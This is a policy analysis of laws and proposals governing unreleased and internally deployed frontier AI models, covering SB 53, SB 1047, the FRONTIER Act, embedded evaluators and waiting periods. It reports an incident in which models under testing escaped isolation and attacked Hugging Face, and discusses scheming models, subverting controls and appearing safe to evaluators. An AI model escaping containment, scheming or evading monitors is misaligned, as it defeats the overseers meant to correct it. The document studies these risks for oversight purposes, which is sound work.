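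The main addition in Illinois's SB 315 is an annual audit. From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor to check whether it has substantially complied with the law, and must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted report. New York's legislature had passed a similar duty, but it was dropped in negotiations that the industry heavily influenced, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). California's legislators had also removed audits from SB 53. If Illinois frameworks cover internal use as California's do, auditors will be able to check what companies say about their unreleased models. SB 315 takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duty to have a framework also starts in 2028.

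### Federal bills

Several bills before Congress would go further, but none has become law. Any that do not pass by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, will lapse.

The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act*, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026. It borrows much of SB 53's language, but it would count loss of control or unauthorised access to a model's weights as an incident even if no one was killed or injured. Developers would have to report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it had occurred. The Hugging Face intrusion would probably qualify, but the bill does not define "loss of control", so a company might argue that models cheating on a test it had set them were misbehaving rather than out of control.

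Some duties would begin at training. A large developer would have to register with the Commerce Department each year to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. It would give the department its owners, addresses and contacts, but not a list of its models. The department would learn about internal models mainly from risk summaries, due every three months as in California. The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess their safety practices, including internal use, at least every six months.

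The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. By default, a suspension order would also cover models made by modifying the original, so a company could not avoid it by fine-tuning a new version. No state law discussed here gives a regulator a comparable power over an unreleased model. But the standard is high, because the bill defines catastrophe much as California does, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage.

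The bill covers only models "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce", and a developer could argue that a model still in training is neither. The ban on unregistered development suggests that the drafters meant to include such models, but the bill does not say so clearly.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, focuses more on release. Developers would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme, and could not deploy an advanced system unless they complied. They would also have to give the department information on request. But the central prohibition applies to deployment, so it would do little to directly limit what a company did with a model it did not release.

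The AI Kill Switch Act excludes structured testing, but the effect of this exclusion would depend on when a test ends. If the exclusion still applied after a model had broken out of its isolated test environment, the Act would not cover accidents like the Hugging Face intrusion. An exclusion that ended when the model escaped would protect ordinary testing without also excluding such accidents.

### China

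China's main rules for generative AI, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, have been in force since August 2023. They exclude companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China. Unlike the EU's scientific exemption, this one does not depend on purpose, so a Chinese company could use a frontier model throughout its business and remain outside the measures as long as the public had no access.

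The measures still affect development indirectly. A company that plans a public service must meet rules on its training data, and a service capable of influencing public opinion needs a security assessment and a filing with the authorities. Only developers that intend to launch a service have to prepare for these checks in advance.

Later rules have added some oversight of research without ending the exclusion. Since December 2023, China's trial measures on science and technology ethics have required ethics review of certain research, including some AI research. Outside experts must re-examine a few sensitive kinds, such as highly autonomous decision systems that could endanger safety or health. This is closer to a conditional exemption than anything in SB 53, because the review happens before the work starts. However, it focuses on research ethics and is not a licensing system for frontier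 models. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 call for better monitoring of AI risks and support for AI research, but do not require approval for unreleased models.

| Law or bill | When duties begin | Main duty before release | Incident report due | Research exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 | Training for incident reports; internal use for risk summaries | Safety framework and quarterly risk summary | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | No general one; deception incidents exclude tests designed to elicit deception |
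| New York: RAISE Act | Broadly as in California | Safety framework and risk summary | 72 hours | University research, in the 2025 bill |
| Illinois: SB 315 | Broadly as in California | Safety framework and annual audit, both from 2028 | 72 hours, or 24 hours in urgent cases | Modelled on California's |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Training | Registration, quarterly risk summary and, for the largest developers, outside assessment | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | Same as California's |
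| China: 2023 interim measures | Offer to the public | Security assessment and filing for some public services | None for unreleased models | All development and use not offered to the public |

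## The case for leaving research exempt

China's interim measures barely regulate an AI model until the public can use it. Some people elsewhere also want the law to govern the release and use of AI but not the research that comes before. Most of those quoted below want AI regulated in some form but object to rules that begin with development. They won their biggest victory in September 2024, when Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047.

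### The fight over SB 1047

Scott Wiener's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. Before training began, a developer would have had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down completely, and publish a safety plan that described its tests and the conditions for a shutdown.

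Before using the model for anything except training, "reasonable evaluation" or legal compliance, the developer would also have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm" and take reasonable care to add safeguards. Critical harms included mass casualties and at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have used or released the model. From 2026, outside auditors would have checked compliance every year.

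SB 1047 contained a partial research exemption. Testing a model did not trigger the assessment, but deploying it internally or launching it publicly did. Under the bill, Anthropic would have had to assess Mythos Preview before its staff began relying on it.

Eight House Democrats from California, led by Representative Zoe Lofgren, wrote to Newsom against the bill on 15 August 2024. They called it "skewed toward addressing extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks" (Roll Call, *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill*, 2024). They thought it neglected harms that were already visible, such as deepfakes. Four days later, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told the speaker of the State Assembly that there was too little evidence for such a restrictive law. They preferred to prevent AI-assisted weapons through federal controls on the physical tools needed to make them.

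Wiener had already answered an earlier letter from Lofgren. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) wrote that the bill was about new pathogens and attacks on power grids or banks, risks the developers themselves acknowledged, and not about "Terminator" scenarios. Both had a point, since the harms in the bill were concrete but neither letter cited a case in which a model had caused one.

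Newsom (2024) gave different reasons in *SB 1047 Veto Message*. He objected that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power. Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, he argued, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. It would also have applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting. He agreed that there was a problem to solve and wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe. He did not argue for exempting research, but a law based on the setting in which people use a model would have little effect on one still in testing.

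The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, still defends that reasoning. In *California's AI Contradiction* (2026), the institute praised Newsom's demand for "empirical evidence and science" and accused him of abandoning it in an executive order on AI about 18 months after the veto.

### Freedom of science

Researchers cannot know in advance what an experiment will find. If they need permission to run it, officials gain influence over which questions they study. EU lawmakers cited "freedom of science" in Recital 25 as a reason for their exemption. Lofgren and Eshoo argued that many of the innovations behind modern AI came from open science, and that openness makes AI systems more transparent and safer.

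However, freedom to investigate a question does not include freedom to put other people at risk. Under Recital 25, researchers should still follow ethical standards and other EU law. The argument from freedom of science is also much stronger when researchers publish their methods, because others can then check and build on the work. It is a good reason to leave a university's interpretability project alone, but it hardly applies to internal deployment, where a company keeps a model secret and uses it to write commercial software.

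### Rules for use instead of development

One argument for exempting research is that a model does no harm until someone uses it, for example to commit fraud or write malware, so the law should punish harmful uses and leave developers free to experiment. R Street Institute's coalition letter, *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, objects mainly that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse". Mark Surman, president of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Roll Call that the bill was like banning raw materials because someone might make something dangerous from them. He feared that a developer who had tested a model properly could be liable after someone else modified it.

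The best reply comes from Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), who also criticize SB 1047, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They point out that a model's tendency to deceive people would develop during training, and that users could do little to detect it. A rule for users makes no sense if the danger is that the model will defraud them. A company might also use a powerful model internally to trade on financial markets or to build its next model.

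Rules on use are not necessarily lighter either. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affected people's access to jobs, loans and other services. Its definition of a decision was so broad that a company could plausibly have needed both a plan and an assessment just to advertise a job on social media.

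The Hugging Face intrusion is a hard case for the use-based view because no customer misused the models. OpenAI was still testing them and had not told them to attack Hugging Face. Even if the use-based view is right, it does not support an exemption for internal deployment. A company whose engineers rely on a model is using it, and it is hard to see why that use should be exempt just because the company also built the model.

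### Rules for systems that nobody understands yet

Lofgren and Eshoo called AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge". They wrote that the standards and tests SB 1047 relied on were underdeveloped and that experts disagreed even about definitions. A legislature that writes rules too early may choose the wrong ones and then be slow to correct them.

Later events support them on one point. In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model that gave better answers by spending more time reasoning about each question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly have missed o1-mini, because its training used too little computing power. They also show that computing power is hard to measure. A regulator would have to decide whether to count failed training runs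 or the computing used to generate training data, and how to treat a model whose design another AI discovered.

Wiener replied that legislators who waited for complete clarity would "never enact any legislation at all". SB 1047 would have let developers design their own tests, so the state would not have needed to know the right test in advance. In a 2025 analysis of SB 53, California State Assembly staff warned that, if lawmakers waited, a sudden leap in AI ability could leave society unprepared. Lawmakers can also relax early rules as they learn more, which American officials did with gene-splicing.

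Uncertainty is a good argument against detailed technical standards, but a weak one against requiring notice and incident reports. A developer doesn't need a settled theory of AI safety to tell a regulator that a model has escaped. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a main purpose of regulation at this stage should be to help governments and the public understand the risks. That purpose applies most to large companies' unreleased models, because outsiders know least about them.

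### Universities and small firms

A large company can hire compliance staff, but a professor may have to do the paperwork personally. Lofgren and Eshoo warned that SB 1047 could entrench the biggest AI companies, and Surman expected it to shut out academics and non-profit groups that build on open-source models. Medical research has the longest record of how much delay compliance duties cause.

The usual answer is a threshold, since few if any universities could spend $100 million on computing to train one model. In 2025, California legislators raised SB 53's revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million to meet opponents' concerns, according to a later State Assembly analysis. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering only companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Unlike California's revenue test, this would cover a laboratory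 that spends that much but sells nothing.

A threshold leaves some problems unsolved. Lofgren and Eshoo feared that if only a few companies had to comply, those companies would gain influence over the regulator. Universities also depend on models that large companies publish, such as Meta's Llama, and fear of liability could lead a company to stop publishing them. Wiener pointed out that developers would not have had to shut down copies outside their possession, but this did not fully address the worry about liability.

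These are reasons to protect small developers and the open models they use. They don't justify exempting a frontier company's internal deployment, because the company can afford the paperwork and is not sharing the model with anyone.

### Safety research that needs dangerous models

Some safety research requires unsafe models. Researchers need "model organisms", which are models deliberately made to misbehave so that the behavior can be studied, and they switch off safeguards to find out what a model can do without them. Rules that discouraged this work could make AI more dangerous.

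Refusals can make a model seem less capable than it is. Suppose a developer tests a model's hacking ability by asking it to break into 100 practice servers, each with a known weakness. The public version refuses 80 of the tasks and succeeds at 15 of the other 20, so it scores 15%. A copy without refusals attempts all 100 and succeeds at 70. The developer might conclude from the first score that the model is a poor hacker, when it had refused most of the tasks. Filters that stop a suspicious answer halfway would also lower the score.

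Both figures are useful. The 15% indicates what a person might get from the public version with a direct request, and the 70% indicates what the model can do. The developer needs the higher figure to decide whether to release the model at all and how closely to guard its weights. A thief with the weights could train the refusals away, and an ordinary user might find wording that gets round them. If the law required every safeguard to stay on during research, the developer could see only the lower figure and mistake a dangerous model for a harmless one.

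OpenAI was running this kind of test before the Hugging Face intrusion. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company's models had "reduced safeguards to allow for full testing of cyber risks" when they got past the controls meant to isolate them. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems.

The best reply is that "safeguards" can mean two different things: refusals and filters, which limit what a model will do when asked, and isolation, restricted permissions and monitoring, which limit what it can reach and how long its actions can go unnoticed. An accurate hacking test requires the developer to remove the refusals but not to weaken the isolation, which should be stronger when the refusals are off. Isolation does make the test somewhat less accurate, because a real attacker can download tools from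 the internet and a fully isolated model cannot. Developers can reduce this problem by putting the tools inside the test environment.

A badly designed law could still discourage testing. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if a company's duties began only when it found a dangerous property in a model, it would have a reason not to look. A long waiting period before each test could also do harm by delaying the discovery of a serious risk. These are good reasons to let researchers remove a model's refusals without asking permission each time, provided the model is properly isolated.

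Of the five arguments, this one gives large companies the strongest case for an exemption, because they have the models that most need testing. But it supports exempting only the tests, so it doesn't cover engineers who use a model without refusals for everyday coding.

### A safe harbour for outside researchers

Outside safety researchers also face obstacles from AI companies. A researcher who tries to make a public chatbot produce malware, in order to report the weakness, may break the company's terms of service. The company could close the researcher's account or sue.

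Longpre and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, asked companies to make two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not take legal action over good-faith research in the public interest if the researcher followed established practice for disclosing security flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not close the researcher's account for such work. They thought it most important that companies not be the only judges of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were under their policies at the time.

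After the veto, Newsom commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended outside evaluations with a safe harbour for the researchers, according to The Verge's *California is trying to regulate its AI giants*. SB 53, California's main AI safety law, then protected employees who report dangers but did not give outside researchers a safe harbour.

Even a full safe harbour would do little to help outsiders study unreleased models, because they have no accounts on them. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face intrusion, they depended on OpenAI for access. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited them to examining activity from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. To study unreleased models independently, researchers would need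 a right of access as well as protection from lawsuits.

### Both sides after July 2026

Wiener thinks the argument over hypothetical risks is settled. "It turns out we were right, and the critics were wrong," he told Mission Local after the intrusion. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, thinks SB 1047 would have given the state a start on mandatory audits and measures to prevent a loss of control.

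The text of SB 1047 partly supports Wiener's belief that it would have covered the intrusion. The models were being evaluated, so the assessment required before use would probably not have applied. OpenAI would have needed a safety plan and the ability to shut the models down, and would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident. The bill's definition of an incident included autonomous behaviour that no user had requested and a critical failure of controls, even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI could still have argued that the intrusion did not "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm. The bill would probably have led OpenAI to report the intrusion to the state, but whether it would have prevented the intrusion is much less certain.

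Lofgren and Representative Ro Khanna, who also signed the August 2024 letter, told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing the bill. Most of the other signatories declined to comment or did not reply. Khanna wants a federal AI Safety Institute to regulate reinforcement learning, the training method he blames for the intrusion. His position favours federal over state law but does not support exempting research, since a rule on how companies train their models would intervene in research more directly than SB 1047 did.

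Newsom's office initially answered critics by pointing to his signing of SB 53, which it described as a law meant to be updated as threats change. He has since moved towards the bill he vetoed. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that his September order asked for proposals on a kill switch, outside evaluators and wider incident reporting. The resulting recommendations include independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). They would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

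These proposals are not yet law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Wolffe (2026) reported in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* that in early December, Newsom was planning another order so that state agencies could start preparing before the legislature votes.

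## The case for exemption on conditions

A middle position would let a company build and use an unreleased model without a regulator's approval if it met certain legal conditions. Supporters mostly accept that nobody knows enough yet to write detailed technical standards, but they think rules should apply before release. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) trace the summer 2026 attacks on Hugging Face and government websites to testing procedures that failed before any customer had access, so duties that began at release would have come too late. In a brief for the Brennan Center for Justice, *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, Toh (2026) likewise wants safeguards to cover "risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors".

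Singer and colleagues argue in *Trust but Verify* that conditions also produce the evidence that later laws will need. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the results, and public bodies check them. One author has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives the companies' risk summaries, and an adviser on the paper has joined OpenAI.

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research wrote the fullest early list of conditions, drawing on the rules for dangerous germs, new chemicals and pesticides. They propose several layers of protection, so that one layer can stop what another misses. They addressed the list to companies, but say this reflects the scope of their work and not a view about who should act. They also suggest that governments could offer companies energy or better security in return for openness. Their list and later proposals together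 contain eight main conditions.

### Before staff use the model

Under a notice condition, a company tells an authority that a model exists and when staff will start using it. Without that notice, oversight is circular, as Kwon and Casper put it, because it requires information that only oversight could compel. The proposed federal AI Risk Evaluation Act, for example, would let officials demand code, data and model weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask. New York's register lists developers but not their internal models, and California has no register. According to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, which would give officials much more information than a model's name.

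Notice becomes a formality if a company files once and then keeps changing the model. Neither state defines which changes require a new disclosure between quarterly summaries, and under the EU's code the developer decides whether a change is "material". An authority could compare notices with reports from staff, or perhaps with a company's purchases of chips and electricity, but it would still struggle to spot a new variant of a model it already knew about.

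The next condition is a risk assessment before staff rely on the model. Stix and colleagues worry most about "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. A scheming model that did AI research could use its work to gain access and computing resources without anyone noticing. The researchers want companies to test for scheming before internal use and give a written account of the model to cleared staff and relevant government agencies. Two new bodies, an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board, would supervise the decision to use the model internally.

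A company can easily satisfy the wording of this condition without achieving its purpose, because it chooses the tests and decides what counts as a bad result, often while its engineers are waiting for the model. Anthropic did a real check of Mythos Preview in its 24-hour review and still underestimated the risk.

Outsiders can also interpret the same evidence differently than the developer does. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July. After seeing a private version of the Risk Report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If stricter duties begin at a threshold, someone outside the company should also assess how close its models are to it.

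Limits on use are meant to stop employees from misusing a model or accidentally directing it badly. Stix and colleagues propose tiers of access based on need and possibly on security clearance. The limits must also cover AI systems, because one system may decide which others to call on. An auditor could check compliance from access logs. The limits are likely to fail gradually, as staff come to trust a model, managers approve more exceptions, and most of the company eventually ends up in the top tier.

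### While the model is in use

Containment is meant to keep a model's mistakes inside the laboratory, especially in tests that remove its refusals. MacCarthy and Beier write that OpenAI's controls were inadequate for the agents in the Hugging Face case, and that the experimenters left the agents unmonitored with enough time and computing power to keep trying to escape. MacCarthy and Beier think existing techniques might have held those agents, but a powerful enough model might escape even the best isolated test environment anyone can build today.

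California's November recommendations call for "verified risk-containment protocols", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026). Verification could still become routine. An inspector who approves a test environment in January approves it only for the models that exist then, and a stronger model may escape it by June.

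Containment also does little to make internal deployment safer. A model that writes a company's code needs access to that code, so the company has to rely more on monitoring. Kwon and Casper argue that when a model can start training runs and change the software that other systems depend on, no single checkpoint, such as an annual audit, captures the combined risk. Stix and colleagues propose combining automated monitoring with human review.

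A company can meet a monitoring rule by keeping logs that nobody reads. An outsider can test for this by trying something forbidden and seeing whether anyone notices, which is close to what David Rein of METR did at Anthropic. A regulator could require such tests without specifying how the monitoring should work.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Independent review is meant to catch what a company has missed or would rather not report. The most ambitious form is embedded evaluation, in which an outsider works inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, follow decisions about its use and talk to staff.

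In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

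Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment where a second opinion would be most useful, though this is still better than having only Anthropic's judgment.

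OpenAI's version is narrower. In November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. The company had already said it wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). A delay is reasonable for a security flaw that others could exploit, but harder to justify for a finding that is merely embarrassing.

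Two of the agreements give a sense of the scope:

- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes their aim as finding out whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. They will look at training, evaluations and internal deployment, and at whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such attempts.
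- **Transluce** has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it will examine how well they capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but thought OpenAI appeared to be retreating from Altman's promise.

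In early December, Apollo Research said that OpenAI had narrowed its AI safety pilot. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), the limits might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models could act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. Apollo had insisted on the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Without that right, readers could have been reassured by a report that found no subversion, even if the assessors had been unable to look for it. Any law that requires independent review should give assessors the same right.

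Funding is another weak point. Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Anthropic also notes that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it. The companies wrote these terms themselves, and without a legal duty they could presumably offer worse ones next year.

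### When something goes wrong

Incident reports are meant to alert an authority to failures that the earlier conditions did not prevent. Reports of near misses would reveal weak safeguards before anyone was hurt. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the EU's AI Office, as Herbosch notes, even though California concluded that its law required no report. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, considers voluntary reports insufficient and wants mandatory reporting and a power to investigate serious incidents.

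State laws do not specify what investigation must follow an incident or what evidence a developer must keep, according to *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026). Under these laws, a company could file an incident report on time and then delete the logs that would show whether the report was accurate.

Too many reports could also defeat the purpose. MacCarthy and Beier cite an Axios report that companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which AI experiments went wrong. An official who spent an hour on each report would need about ten years to read 20,000 of them. Singer and colleagues treat how to sort incident information as one of the main choices California has to make. One sensible arrangement would require a prompt report each time a model gets past its containment or monitoring, and periodic totals for minor failures.

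Protection for staff who report problems supports all the other conditions, because employees may be the only people who know that a notice was false or that nobody reads the logs. Courts and labour authorities would enforce it. Kwon and Casper found that California's law protects only certain employees and that New York's RAISE Act contains no such protection. An engineer outside the protected group who saw a colleague switch off a monitor might reasonably keep quiet. Embedded evaluators give staff someone else to tell, but only if the company lets staff talk to them privately.

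### Whether conditions favour large companies

People who would leave research exempt fear that conditions will protect the leading companies. This is plausible because Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Qualified evaluators are also scarce. METR already works inside Anthropic and OpenAI, so a law requiring every developer to have an embedded evaluator could leave a newcomer waiting for one.

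Much of this is avoidable because some conditions cost far more than others. A small company can send a notice, keep its logs and report an escape without a compliance department. A legislature could limit on-site review to the biggest developers, as the FRONTIER Act would with outside assessments, and pay for evaluators from a common fund. A company about to cross the threshold would still face a sudden jump in costs.

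The large companies may also end up writing the rules. OpenAI has published four areas and seven principles for assessors, and these could become the norm without official standards. Under California's recommendations, the state would set baseline standards instead. This would reduce the companies' influence, but only if the state has enough expertise of its own to write the standards.

### Whether a regulator can check a summary

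Critics who want stricter rules object instead that an official who sees only a company's summary cannot tell what it leaves out. For example, Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August 2026 risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

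The public sentence was defensible, but it left out most of the uncertainty. The difference became public because METR had read both versions and could publish its view. The California and New York laws do not require companies to supply the evaluation data behind their risk summaries, and Kwon and Casper found no mechanism for independent verification in either. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which introduced the "trust but verify" approach, itself warned that "Transparency alone is insufficient".

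This is a strong objection to conditions that consist mainly of paperwork. Supporters can answer it by giving the regulator, or an evaluator who answers to the regulator, a right to see the evidence behind a summary. Companies will object that every extra copy of their secrets is another target for thieves. This concern is fair, since even METR had two security incidents in 2026, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Inspecting the evidence on the company's premises would reduce the risk. Kwon and Casper note that American nuclear inspectors already work on site, with live access to monitoring data.

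## The case against exempting the strongest models

The middle position's conditions mostly leave a company free to use a new model once it has met them. Some critics would end that freedom for the strongest models. They consider a frontier model already deployed if it does real work inside the company that built it, so they think a research exemption should no longer cover it. Some also think nobody should build certain models. The critics' proposals range from a wait of a few days to a ban with prison sentences of up to 20 years.

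### Why internal use counts as deployment

A model inside an AI company usually has more access and often fewer safeguards than a public one. Gioino's *'We can't trust them completely'* (2026) reports that the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written with leading staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, said that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026): "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." He expects a capable model with bad goals to do damage during training or internal tests, before any customer sees it. The Hugging Face intrusion, which came from models in testing, is consistent with that.

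Internal models also help build the next ones. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a blog post from mid-2026, describes how a model doing AI research inside a company could pass on unintended goals to a more capable successor that it helps build. The company tests the successor before release, but by then the successor may be good enough at appearing safe to pass, and the company will badly want to sell it. On this account, the first model has to be checked before it starts work. The scenario is hypothetical, and it assumes that nobody would notice the tampering.

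The paper also raises the concern that existing laws make the problem worse. The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 both tie important duties to a model's release, which gives a company a reason to delay release while its staff keep using the model.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts much of this argument. In November 2026 he proposed that companies assess the risks each time they begin to train a new frontier model or deploy one internally. Under his proposal, the government could block either step if the risk to the public was unacceptable. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) doubts that officials could avoid contested judgment calls, because the science of risk assessment is immature. He still supports giving the government this power, because the alternative is to let companies weigh risks to the public against their own profits.

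### How long a new model should wait

A waiting period requires less judgment. US drug law requires a 30-day wait before a first human trial, and several people want something similar for AI research. They disagree about what the wait should block and when it should begin.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", in which models build their successors unaided. He thinks AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon. He would bar a model with significantly greater capabilities from helping to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.

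Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Häggström (2026) quotes the commitment in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. It covers "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", so staff could use the new model for other work from the first day. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

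Anna Wang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a rule that would block far more. A developer would send an auditor a hash (a short fingerprint of the exact weights) for each training snapshot it wanted to use. Staff could use that snapshot only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named snapshot early, for example to counter a harmful model that was already causing damage.

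Wang would let the developer keep training during the wait. She argues that if training stopped too, developers would save fewer snapshots for testing, and better training methods would accumulate unused and produce a larger jump later.

*How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests a much longer delay. Companies could not use a model for AI research until perhaps nine months after it finished training. The public would probably get each model before the company's own researchers could use it for that work, which reverses the present order.

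In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel proposes requiring that a model spend at least 90 days in public use before it helps build its successor. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, would allow only publicly released models in internal research and development, but sets no minimum number of days.

| Proposal | What it blocks | How long | Who checks |
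|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Using a much stronger model to improve future models | 60 to 90 days at first | A qualified agency can lengthen the wait |
| Anthropic's experiment | Using a new frontier model for capabilities research | 14 days | Voluntary |
| Wang | All internal use except safety testing | 10 days, possibly rising to 90 | An auditor, who holds the fingerprint |
| Patel | Using a model to build its successor | At least 90 days of public use | Anyone can see the release, but not the internal use |
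| Brinton | Using an unreleased model for internal research and development | Until release | As for Patel |
| AI Futures Project | Using a newer model for AI research | About nine months after training | Auditors with access to the company's systems |

Claude Mythos Preview illustrates the difference. Anthropic's staff received an early version on 24 February 2026. If the waiting periods had started that day, Wang's initial wait would have ended on 6 March, Anthropic's on 10 March, and Amodei's between 25 April and 25 May. The nine-month rule would have kept the model out of AI research until 24 November. Patel's waiting period would not have started in February, because Anthropic had not released the model.

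Two estimates suggest that the shorter waits would delay advanced AI by about five months at most, less than the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped slowing down might gain. Lifland and his colleagues modelled a 60-to-90-day wait from January 2027 and found that it delayed AI that could fully automate AI research by about two months, and AI that could automate nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. During each wait, researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker.

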